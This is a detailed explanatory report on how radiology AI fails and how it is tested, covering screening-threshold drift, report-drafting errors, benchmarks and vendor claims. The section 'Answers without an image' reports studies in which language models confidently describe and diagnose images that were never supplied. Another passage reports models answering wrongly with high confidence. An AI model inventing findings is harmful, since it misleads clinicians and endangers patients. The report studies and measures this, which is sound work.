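A network's score is not necessarily a probability. The children's hip model gave some normal growth plates scores above 0.73, but that does not mean 73% of such marks are fractures. Kelly and colleagues note that their system's scores do not translate exactly into a woman's chance of having cancer. A score has a practical meaning only after someone has checked how often images with that score show disease in similar patients.

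The software may also flag the right examination for the wrong reason. Most studies count a flag as correct if the woman has cancer, wherever the mark is. When Google's system flagged interval cancers, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases. In the services that had data on the tumour's position, it marked the tumour itself in 58%. A radiologist who examined a misplaced mark and found nothing there could reasonably dismiss the flag, even though the study would count it as correct.

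Problems can also arise in how results are labelled, displayed or transferred. The chest X-ray triage product sometimes detected an opacity but called it a nodule. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) reports that testers in Moscow found that a mammography product's output did not meet the city's requirements for labelling and display. In the UK, the national breast screening software could not receive AI results automatically at the time of Kelly's study.

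### The largest recent UK test

Kelly and colleagues, including Google researchers, tested version 1.2 of the system on mammograms from 115,973 women aged 50–70. Five NHS screening services took most of the images in 2015 and 2016. The researchers compared the software with the first radiologist or radiographer to read each examination, and followed the women for up to 39 months.

| | AI | First reader |
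|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Recall rate, all women | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Recall rate, first screen | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Recall rate, later screens (calculated from the rows above) | about 6.4% | about 4.5% |

Both sensitivities look low because the reference standard included cancers found after the original screen. The researchers counted 2,001 cancers: 876 found at the original screen, 336 interval cancers, and 789 found at the next screen three years later. Many of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent on the first mammogram. When the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screen, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%.

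The software flagged about 200 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or about five for each extra cancer. It did best on first screens, where it raised far fewer false alarms than the readers. Readers normally have an advantage over the software because they can compare a woman's images with her earlier ones, but a first screen has no earlier images. On later screens, the software would have recalled more women than the readers did.

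The software also flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the cancers found at the next screen. If 58% of these flags were on the tumour, the software marked the right place in about one in seven interval cancers.

The researchers then simulated replacing the second human reader with the software. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though the number of arbitration reads rose by 60%. The new arrangement picked up 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. These gains are probably an upper limit, because the simulation counted cancers that would have reached arbitration or further tests and could not measure how many of the software's correct flags the arbitrators would have dismissed.

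### When the live images are different

The same team ran the system in shadow mode at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. In shadow mode, software processes live examinations but clinicians do not see its output. Within about two weeks it was clear that the threshold was wrong.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
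| Service 1, revised threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, revised threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The revised threshold met this target at the first service, but at the second the software's rate was still more than five points above the reader's. If the original threshold had gone into routine use, the software would have recommended two to three times as many recalls as the first reader, and arbitrators would have had to review them.

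The software could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new images, judged by cancers found at the screening itself. But a threshold chosen on images from about 2016 flagged too many women in 2023. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a system was built or tuned on and those it now receives. Kelly and colleagues suggest that newer scanners, changes in the readers' behaviour and a different mix of women all contributed.

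In the older mammograms, the software's recall rate already differed between scanners. It would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic scanner, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer replacement, the Selenia Dimensions. Differences between the two groups of women may explain part of this gap.

A change to a scanner's software can be harder to notice than a change of scanner. The software processes each image to make it clearer to human eyes, and an engineer can change this processing during a routine upgrade. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which AI began to recall about four times as many cases after an upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, though the difference was hardly visible to the eye. Resetting the threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

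UK services would meet this problem often. Mackenzie's team collected the settings of 498 mammography machines and found seven models, each with two to seven versions of its operating software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard radiation dose and others used 150%, which affects how grainy the images are. The problem also affects other types of scan. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) found that some AI models for detecting breast cancer on ultrasound coped with an update to the machines' software, while others did poorly.

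The AI product also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial product, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the highest score but 11 dropped below it, including three that both radiologists had found clearly suspicious. Among interval cancers, 23 rose and 24 dropped, so radiologists would have had to relearn which cancers the software tended to miss.

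### Differences between groups of patients

Software may be less accurate for groups that were rare in its training images. Brady and colleagues warn in a joint statement from the radiological societies that accuracy can differ by sex, ethnicity or income, and that the people who labelled the images can also introduce these differences. Kelly and colleagues compared the software with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and local deprivation, and found no consistent disadvantage for any group.

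For two groups, the figures were too uncertain to rule out that the software's sensitivity was more than five percentage points below the first reader's. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the software's sensitivity was seven points higher, but with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer in a group with only 21. The software also tended to give Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat higher scores than their cancer rates justified, though mainly at thresholds outside the range the team used.

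For the smaller groups, finding no clear difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150–200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they say would take 10,000–15,000 examinations. At the rate of screen-detected cancers in their own data, it would take 20,000–26,000. They also excluded most women who had not returned for a later screen, who may include women whom health services already reach poorly.

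Demographic differences can also be hard to separate from differences in the disease. The 2025 subgroup evaluation of mammography networks included race, age, breast density and type of abnormality in the same analysis because these often overlap. In that analysis, misses were significantly linked to architectural distortion but not to race.

### Why drift is hard to see when disease is rare

A gradual loss of accuracy after installation, usually called drift, is hardest to detect in screening, where few women have cancer. A service that screens 500 women a week might find four cancers. If the software's sensitivity for those cancers falls from 90% to 80%, it misses one extra cancer every two and a half weeks on average. By the usual statistical standards, the service would need about 85 cancers, or five months of screening, for an 80% chance of distinguishing this drop from chance variation.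 This estimate counts only the cancers that human readers found, and some of those that everyone missed will take up to three years to appear.

Kelly's team used the recall rate because it responds much faster. If the software normally flags 6% of women and that rate doubles, the example service will see 60 flags in a week instead of 30. But the recall rate barely changes when the software misses more cancers. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% doubles the number of missed cancers but removes less than one flag per 1,000 examinations.

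Normal variation adds to the difficulty. In the London run, recall and cancer detection rates varied substantially from week to week for both the software and the human readers. The two months of data covered 9,266 examinations but included only 73 cancers, too few for firm conclusions about particular groups of women.

### What testing and monitoring can detect

Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals test software on their own patients before using it and watch for drift afterwards. A hospital that tests on stored examinations does not have to wait for cancers to be diagnosed, because it can choose past patients whose diagnoses it already knows. It can include enough cancers to measure sensitivity, images from each of its scanners, and difficult subgroups such as untreated pneumothorax. But a test set with many extra cancers will exaggerate the positive predictive value, so the hospital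 has to recalculate that value using the real prevalence among its patients. The test also cannot predict how the software will perform after the next scanner upgrade.

Shadow mode tests the connections between systems as well as the network. It shows how many current examinations the software cannot process, how often it raises a flag and whether the result arrives in time. In London, the AI reading was ready a median of 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human reading came about two days after it. Readers do not see the AI result, so their judgements remain an independent comparison, but this also means shadow mode cannot show how radiologists will behave once the marks are visible.

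*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a method from factories that a hospital can use after installing an AI product. Staff set a normal range for measures such as the flag rate, and investigate when a result falls outside it. Tracking each scanner separately helps, because a jump on one machine can be hard to see in the average of ten. Medical physicists already take test images on UK mammography machines, and Mackenzie's audit used the settings stored with those images. A service could use the same records to spot an upgrade and check the flag rate from that date. Radiologists' disagreements with the software are another signal. Rerunning a fixed set of old examinations will show whether a new version of the AI product behaves differently, but not whether the scanners have changed.

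When monitoring finds a problem, the remedy depends on the cause. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can correct moderate drift, as it partly did in London, but that larger changes in the images may require retraining. A retrained network is a new version, so the hospital has to test it again.

Misses remain the hardest errors to monitor. The most practical check is to look up the AI score for each patient whom doctors later diagnose, and count how many the software had cleared. This gives a prompt answer only while radiologists still read the examinations that the software clears. If a programme stopped reading them, it would have to wait for interval cancers or the next round of screening to discover the software's misses.

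## How systems that draft reports fail

Vision-language models, the type of AI model that drafts reports, can make more kinds of error than detection software because they write sentences instead of scoring each finding on a fixed list. A sentence can place a real tumour in the wrong lung, or describe a change since the last scan that never happened. Drafting models also learn from example images, so they are as vulnerable to shortcuts and distribution shift as detection software.

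### From image to sentence

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. A connecting layer translates those numbers into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the translated image with the doctor's request and writes the report one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word:

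probability of the report = P(first word | image, request) × P(second word | first word, image, request) × …

A model that drafts reports predicts each word from the words before it as well as from the image. After "the heart is normal in", the next word is almost certainly "size", whatever the image shows. Developers train the model to predict the words of radiologists' reports, and much of that text is stock phrases. If 1% of the training X-rays show a pneumothorax (leaked air around a lung), a model that always writes "no pneumothorax" is right 99% of the time without using the image.

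The text of an AI-drafted report is equally fluent whether the image strongly supports a finding or hardly affected the choice of words. Radiologists who are unsure tend to write "possible" or "cannot exclude". A model may write these phrases even when the image is clear, because they are common in similar reports.

### Five types of error

Suppose the man with the six-week cough has a 2 cm nodule in his left lung that was not there a year ago, and a little fluid around his right lung. A draft of his report could go wrong in five ways.

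| Type of error | What the draft contains | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Fracture of the right sixth rib" | No fracture |
| Omission | "The lungs are clear", or no mention of the nodule | A nodule in the left lung |
| Wrong side or location | "Nodule in the right lung" | The nodule is in the left lung |
| Wrong severity | "Large amount of fluid around the right lung" | A small amount |
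| False comparison | "Nodule unchanged since last year" | No nodule last year |

The false comparison may be the most harmful error in the table after the omission. A nodule that has not grown is less likely to be cancer, so the man's doctor might not order a CT scan. A model that receives only the current image can still write "unchanged" because the word is common in the reports used for training. A model that also receives the earlier image can misjudge the change. Developers increasingly offer this comparison as a feature. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026), an announcement from a radiology software company, promotes a model that describes what has changed since an earlier study. The radiologist has to open both images to check the comparison.

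An invented finding, such as a rib fracture, is easier to catch than an omission because the draft gives a location for the radiologist to check. The radiologist can find an omission only by searching the whole image, and may stop early if the draft correctly describes another finding, such as fluid. This error is called satisfaction of search. If a draft for an abdominal CT does not mention the pancreas, the radiologist also cannot tell whether the model found it normal or never assessed it.

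SimonMed (2026), a US chain of imaging centres, found frequent omissions when it tested a drafting model on chest X-rays from 143 of its sites. The model had learned from more than five million X-rays and their reports, but it missed more than a third of lung nodules (sensitivity 62.6%). After SimonMed trained it further on 150,000 of its own examinations, sensitivity rose to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. If 5% of X-rays showed a nodule, the improved model would still miss about 10 nodules per 1,000 examinations. A radiologist would have to search 90 to 100 X-rays whose drafts mentioned no nodule to find each missed nodule.

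### Answers without an image

Experiments that leave the image out give the clearest evidence that fluent text need not depend on an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about medical and other images and sent them, with no image attached, to leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind commonly used in AI testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

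The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and brain MRIs, 200 times each without providing an image. It sometimes answered that the image was normal or missing, but overall it more often diagnosed disease, including some conditions that would need urgent treatment. In a hospital, this could happen whenever an image failed to upload.

*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a lower rate. When a Carnegie Mellon University student left the images out of cases, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of them, using assumptions based on the patients' demographics. The two rates measure different things, since a model can describe an imaginary image without diagnosing a disease.

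Asadi and colleagues then examined what this means for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images.

Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This share, called the mirage score, was among the highest on the medical benchmarks. The score does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them, its mirage score would be 71%.

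The team took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen before, it beat every leading model tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answer options evidently gave away many of the answers, so a high score on ReXVQA does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

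The researchers also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. The fall probably exaggerates the problem. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove about 49% of the questions by luck, and the method removes easy questions along with flawed ones. Asadi and colleagues claim only that these tests often cannot show whether models used the images, not that models never use them.

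A developer can test a drafting model by running it with and without the image and comparing the drafts. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label suspect answers, then tests whether those answers can be identified from the model's internal calculations. The comparison is less useful for a single patient, because a model may correctly write "the lungs are clear" about healthy lungs with or without the image. But if drafts for hundreds of examinations barely change when the images are removed, the model is relying on something other than the images. Asadi and colleagues report that a system with built-in checks of this kind stopped a group of heart-imaging models from describing images they had not been given, without reducing their diagnostic accuracy.

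### Whether the model knows when it is wrong

A radiologist could check drafts more efficiently if the model gave a reliable confidence score with each one. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* lists such scores among the desirable features of a drafting system. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) had a model rate its confidence in its own reports and compared the ratings with an automatic measure of report quality.

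| Stated confidence | Original model: reports | Original model: quality | Retrained model: reports | Retrained model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 6,081 | 0.426 | 4,634 | 0.471 |
| 8 or more | 5,128 | 0.447 | 2,106 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 0.447 | 53 | 0.642 |

Reports that the original model gave its top confidence rating were no better than those it rated 8 or more. After the researchers trained the model to rate itself more accurately, the reports it rated highly were better, but only 53 reports received the top rating. Accurate confidence ratings were harder to achieve for individual sentences than for whole reports. This limits the benefit to radiologists, who need to know which sentences might be wrong.

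### How researchers grade drafts

The most direct way to grade a draft is for radiologists to compare it with the image and count the clinically significant errors, meaning those that could affect the patient's care. This is slow, and radiologists often disagree about what counts as one. In the study by Bender and colleagues, specialists agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a report contained a discrepancy.

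Developers therefore also use automatic scores, most of which compare the draft with a radiologist's report on the same scan. The simplest scores count matching words. If the radiologist wrote "no pneumothorax is seen in the left lung" and the draft has "a pneumothorax is seen in the left lung", seven of the eight words match but the meaning is reversed. Newer scores extract the findings from each report or use a language model to count errors. In *CLEAR*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing scores are still not detailed enough to capture subtle clinical differences, and propose comparing reports finding by finding in a table.

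Scoring a draft against a radiologist's report also assumes that the report is correct. If the radiologist missed a nodule and the draft correctly mentions it, the draft loses marks. *RadRef* (2026) avoids this by using a second vision-language model to judge from the image whether each finding is present. Its rankings of reports agreed with radiologists' rankings 73.1% of the time (margin of error 61% to 84%), compared with 50% for guessing. With other models as the judge, agreement ranged from 43% to 69%. Even the best judge was sometimes confidently wrong about whether a finding was present. Scores like this can help a developer compare two systems over thousands of reports, but they are too unreliable to approve one patient's draft.

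Some favourable results come from an easier task than reading scans. TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI* describes a study in which 10 clinicians graded impressions, the short conclusions of reports, for 200 CT scans of cancer patients without knowing who or what had written them. They rated a specialised model's impressions about as complete and correct as radiologists' own. Its impressions averaged 34 words, compared with 41 for radiologists and 75 for a general-purpose model. Staff from Rad AI, which makes the specialised model, took part in the study. Both AI models summarised findings that a radiologist had already written, so the study did not test whether they could read a scan.

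### General-purpose models on difficult cases

Patients and doctors can also upload scans to general-purpose chatbots, which were not built for radiology. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested whether five leading models could diagnose 50 difficult cases from images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The same research group, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, updated the results two months later in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). The update used the same cases, which the lab keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

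| Reader | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, average of three runs through its programming interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one run through its website | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5, the best model in September 2025 | 30% |

In one case, GPT-5 failed to locate the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel problem, while Gemini 3 Pro found the swollen appendix and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. Gemini's lead over trainees, 51% to 45%, is less certain than it appears, because it amounts to three cases out of 50 and Gemini's own score varied between 26 and 30 cases over three runs. Its best run was still more than 11 cases behind the qualified radiologists.

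The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on the second version of the test, from July 2026, which compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. By accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The main score also takes confidence into account. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If each case is worth one point, a model that answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right scores 20, because it loses 40 points for its wrong answers. It would score 60 if it had answered "I don't know" in those 40 cases.

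The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on this measure, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Models built for medicine and models anyone can download answered almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

Harrison.ai's results suggest the opposite. The company announced that its specialised model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, had a median score of 86.5 on a version of an exam that UK radiology trainees take, where the pass mark was about 73, and that none of the other models it tested passed. The two tests used different cases, and the company chose the exam and tested its own product, so neither result shows whether specialised models are better.

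RadLE also uses cases selected for their difficulty, which are far from routine work. Most patients who have a chest X-ray do not have a rare disease. A model that recognises an unusual tumour when asked for a diagnosis could still leave a small nodule out of an ordinary report.

### What companies report about their products

The largest evaluation of drafted reports comes from the maker of the drafting software, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the US group Radiology Partners. In November 2026 it announced results from 237,905 examinations that radiologists had originally read without AI. Its models drafted new reports, and the company compared these with the originals for 50 conditions. Panels of US radiologists then reviewed a random sample of cases in which one or both reports mentioned a condition, but they did not know which had mentioned it. The company's main measure,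 the enhanced detection rate, is the number of extra findings in the drafts that the panels confirmed, expressed as an increase over what the radiologists had detected.

| Type of examination | Examinations | Conditions | Average enhanced detection | Range between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71,707 | 35 | 40.9% | 5.2–109.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 100,000 | 10 | 43.4% | 12.7–57.5% |
| X-ray of bones, joints or abdomen | 66,198 | 5 | 23.9% | 6.8–45.8% |

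These gains are large, and some involve serious conditions, including a 50.4% increase in detection of pancreatic masses on CT. But the enhanced detection rate does not reflect findings that the drafts left out. If radiologists reported 100 real findings and the drafts added 40 others, the rate would be 40%. It would still be 40% if the drafts also left out 60 of the radiologists' findings, although they would then contain only 80 of the 140, fewer than the original reports. The rate also excludes findings that both the radiologists and the drafts missed, because the panels reviewed only cases that at least one had flagged. Some of the extra findings may be minor, such as old fractures that a radiologist saw and chose not to mention.

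Expert reviewers found no errors in 91.2% of Mosaic's chest X-ray drafts, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. For X-rays of bones, joints and the abdomen, 3.7% of drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the originals. For CT, the company says only that the rate was comparable or lower. If these results hold up, the drafts were at least as accurate as the reports radiologists wrote alone. But by October 2026, the models were drafting reports on more than 37,000 examinations a day for radiologists to review. If 3.7% of those drafts had a clinically significant error, radiologists would need to catch nearly 1,400 a day.

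Mosaic also reports that radiologists' efficiency rose by 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays once they had the drafts. This compares the same radiologists before and after, but only those who had read at least 50 drafts, so it may leave out people who tried the software and gave up. In March, AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* had reported an 18% gain for the company's chest X-ray model.

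Aidoc, another company, has a drafting product called First Read. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of it on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. The evaluation found 45% fewer clinically significant discrepancies on CT, and 31% fewer on X-rays, when clinicians used the drafts. It measured clinicians' final reports, which matter more to patients than the drafts Mosaic compared with original reports. But Yesil's summary does not give the original discrepancy rate or explain who decided what the correct report was. A 45% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 5.5% or from 1% to 0.55%, and the second would prevent far fewer errors.

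None of these products has FDA clearance. Cognita, Mosaic's AI lab, received a breakthrough designation for its chest X-ray model in March 2026, and Aidoc (2026) announced one for First Read in June. The designation gives a company faster access to the FDA's reviewers while it seeks authorisation, but it does not mean that the FDA has found the product safe and effective. First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, so it does not apply to the CT result above. Radiologists at Radiology Partners use Mosaic's models under a research protocol. The rules differ in Europe, where a2z Radiology AI (2026) can sell software that drafts reports for CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. In the US, the company has clearance only for triage software.

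### Language models as proofreaders

Hospitals can also use language models to check reports that people have written. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 95,582 reports on X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Human reviewers found at least one text error in 4.6% of the reports, such as describing a fracture on the left and then mentioning the right in the conclusion. Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, identified the reports containing errors with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a separate test on harder examples, it identified 96% of the errors by type, compared with 45–67% for radiologists. It took about six seconds per report, while the radiologists took about a minute.

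Even at this accuracy, between one in ten and one in six of the model's alarms were false, which a radiologist could probably tolerate. About 4,400 of the reports contained errors and 91,200 did not. With a specificity of exactly 99%, the model would raise about 900 false alarms alongside 4,350 correct ones. The study's F1 score of 0.94, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, implies closer to 500 false alarms.

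False alarms may be more of a problem elsewhere. At a second hospital, the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity fell to 94%. If both were 94% and errors were as common there as at the first hospital, more than half of the alarms would be false.

The proofreader checks only whether the text is consistent with itself. It can catch a draft that places a nodule in the left lung in one sentence and the right lung in another, but not one that puts the nodule in the wrong lung throughout or never mentions it.

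## Comparing the accuracy of AI and human readings

A hospital deciding how closely to check AI readings needs to know how often the software is wrong, how often its radiologists are wrong, and how often both are wrong about the same patient. Most studies report a sensitivity and a specificity for each reader. These figures can mislead if the study's design favours one reader, and they are not enough to work out how many patients both readers got wrong.

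### What makes a comparison fair

Few studies meet all the following conditions for a fair comparison of AI and human readers. Both should assess the same patients with the same clinical information, and researchers should judge their readings against a reference standard that depends on neither. Disease should be about as common among the test patients as in the clinic that will use the software, and researchers should set the AI's threshold before they see any results.

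A fair comparison tests AI and radiologists on the same images, because some sets of images are much harder to read than others. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) lists one study in which radiologists had an AUC (the chance that a reader ranks a patient with the disease above one without it) of 0.814 and another in which they had 0.930. Software with an AUC of 0.87 on a third set of images would look more accurate than the radiologists in the first study but less accurate than those in the second.

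An independent reference standard is harder to arrange. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* tested software for detecting bleeding in the brain on 2,960 head CTs, using reviewed radiology reports as the reference standard. The software had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 96.2%. But some of its 101 false positives may have been real bleeds that the reports had missed, and when the software and the report both missed a bleed, the software's reading counted as correct.

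Adding other radiologists solves this only if they judge the scans independently. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists rechecked head CTs for a UK company that reads scans remotely. Each auditor looked at the scan, then at the original report and the AI output, before judging the case. An auditor who had overlooked a small bleed would learn of it from the report or the AI output, unless both had missed it.

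Checking AI and human readings against an independent test gives a firmer answer. AuntMinnie's *AI model can detect, segment cerebral aneurysms on CTA* describes software that looks for aneurysms, weak spots where an artery wall bulges outwards. Researchers tested it on scans from 112 patients who had also undergone catheter angiography, in which doctors inject dye through a tube in the arteries. Measured against the angiography results, the software had an AUC of 0.93 and the original radiology reports had an AUC of 0.91. But the patients were not a realistic mix, because catheter angiography is invasive and doctors reserve it for patients they already have reason to worry about.

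That mix most affects the share of alarms that are false. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* tested aneurysm software on 404 brain MRI scans, of which 207 (51%) showed an aneurysm. The newer version found 93.9% of the aneurysms and made 0.88 false marks per scan, so about 39% of its marks were right. In the general population, 3–4% of people have an aneurysm, according to *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions*. If 1,000 people were scanned and 3% of them had one aneurysm each, the software would, at the same rates, make about 28 correct marks and 880 false ones, so about 3% of its marks would be right.

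Radiologists also do worse without information they normally have. In the Norwegian study of false positives on mammograms, for example, radiologists dismissed far more of the AI's findings when they could see a woman's earlier images. A laboratory test that shows radiologists only the current scan gives them the same information as the software but underestimates how well they read in practice. The choice of human reader matters too. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared software that detects bleeding with the trainees on call at a Geneva hospital, using every emergency head CT for suspected bleeding over three months. This comparison is useful to a hospital that wants help at night, but it cannot show whether the software would match a specialist.

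Researchers who choose the AI's threshold after seeing the answers make the software look better than it is, because they can try hundreds of thresholds and keep the one that worked best on these particular patients, partly by luck. In two of the nine mammography studies that Ciurescu's team examined for sensitivity and specificity, researchers chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) on the same images they used for the evaluation. Picking the best of several products after the test causes a similar problem. In one Swedish study of several systems, the best had an AUC of 0.956 and the middle one 0.922. Ciurescu and colleagues used the best one in the first version of their paper, then switched to the middle one because using the best had biased the average upwards.

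### Ten years of mammography studies

Ciurescu's team searched for studies published from 2015 to 2025 that tested deep-learning software on screening mammograms, but none published before 2019 qualified. Fourteen of the qualifying studies reported an AUC for the software alone. Together they covered about 1.2 million examinations and 9,392 cancers.

The average AUC was 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858–0.915). A confidence interval describes how precisely the researchers know the average. A hospital about to install the software needs the prediction interval instead, which is the range where another study's result would probably fall. That interval was much wider, at 0.731–0.960, because results varied between studies by far more than chance would explain.

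The table below converts these values into numbers of cancers for a service that screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. It assumes that the software's scores follow bell curves of equal width in women with and without cancer, and that the service sets the threshold for a specificity of 95%. Real scores do not follow these curves exactly, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| AUC | Pairs in which the healthy woman gets the higher score | Cancers flagged, out of 80 |
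|---|---|---|
| 0.731 (bottom of the prediction interval) | 27% | about 18 |
| 0.890 (average) | 11% | about 43 |
| 0.960 (top of the prediction interval) | 4% | about 64 |

A hospital that knew only the average could therefore end up with software that flags most cancers or software that misses three-quarters of them, with the same number of false alarms in either case. The interval covers different products as well as different programmes, so a hospital can narrow it by finding tests of the exact product and version on similar women and scanners. The hospital would still need to run the software on its own past examinations.

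The researchers could not explain why the results varied so much. Studies that added extra cancers to the test set had an average AUC of 0.891, and those that used ordinary screening populations had 0.889, so the unrealistically high share of cancers did not raise the AUC. Reported accuracy was no higher in later studies than in earlier ones. The four European studies agreed closely and had an average AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.840 for six studies outside Europe and North America. But three of the four European studies tested software developed on European data, so the difference could come from the software, the women screened or the way the screening programmes work.

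The AUC is also a poor guide to how software performs in use, because it averages over every possible threshold. One system can detect far more cancers than another at the threshold a screening programme would choose, yet have the same AUC because the other does better at thresholds that would recall half of all women. Ciurescu and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to sensitivity and specificity. In the nine studies that reported both, the software had an average sensitivity of 73.3% and specificity of 92.4%, so it missed roughly one cancer in four. Ciurescu and colleagues describe this as broadly comparable to a single human reader and well short of double reading with arbitration.

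Even that average combines studies that chose the threshold in different ways. Besides the two studies that tuned the threshold on their test images, three matched the software's specificity to a human reader's, and four used a threshold from the vendor or built into the model. Matching specificity gives the clearest comparison, because any difference in sensitivity is then a real advantage rather than the result of a more or less cautious setting.

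Only three of the 14 studies reported an AUC for human readers on the same women.

| Study | AI | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz (2019) | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| Marinovich (2023) | 0.830 | 0.930 |
| Kwon (2024) | 0.800 | 0.740 |

The software did better in two studies and clearly worse in the third, so the accuracy evidence that Ciurescu's team collected does not show whether AI or a radiologist reads mammograms better. The team rates the certainty of that evidence as very low. Their first screen of titles and abstracts also caught only 18 of the 24 eligible studies in the databases they searched, and they found the rest through later checks.

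### Blood clots and bleeding on CT

One reader can have higher sensitivity than another and still make more mistakes. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (2023) compared software that detects brain bleeds with general radiologists, checking both against a consensus of experts. The software had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 88% and 98% for the radiologists. If 100 of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the software would find four more bleeds than the radiologists and raise 18 more false alarms. In the study, the software's readings differed from the experts' on 4.17% of scans, compared with 3.03% for the radiologists. The radiologists found all 14 cases of bleeding around the surface of the brain, which can need immediate surgery, and the software found 13.

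Agreement between AI and radiologists can also look more impressive than it is. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study of Aidoc software at Northwell Health, a large US hospital group. The software looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. It matched the radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 chest CTs taken over 18 months, with agreement of 98.18% on negative scans and 93.75% on positive ones. Those rates imply that roughly one scan in ten or eleven was positive, so software that never flagged anything would have matched the radiologists on about 90% of scans.

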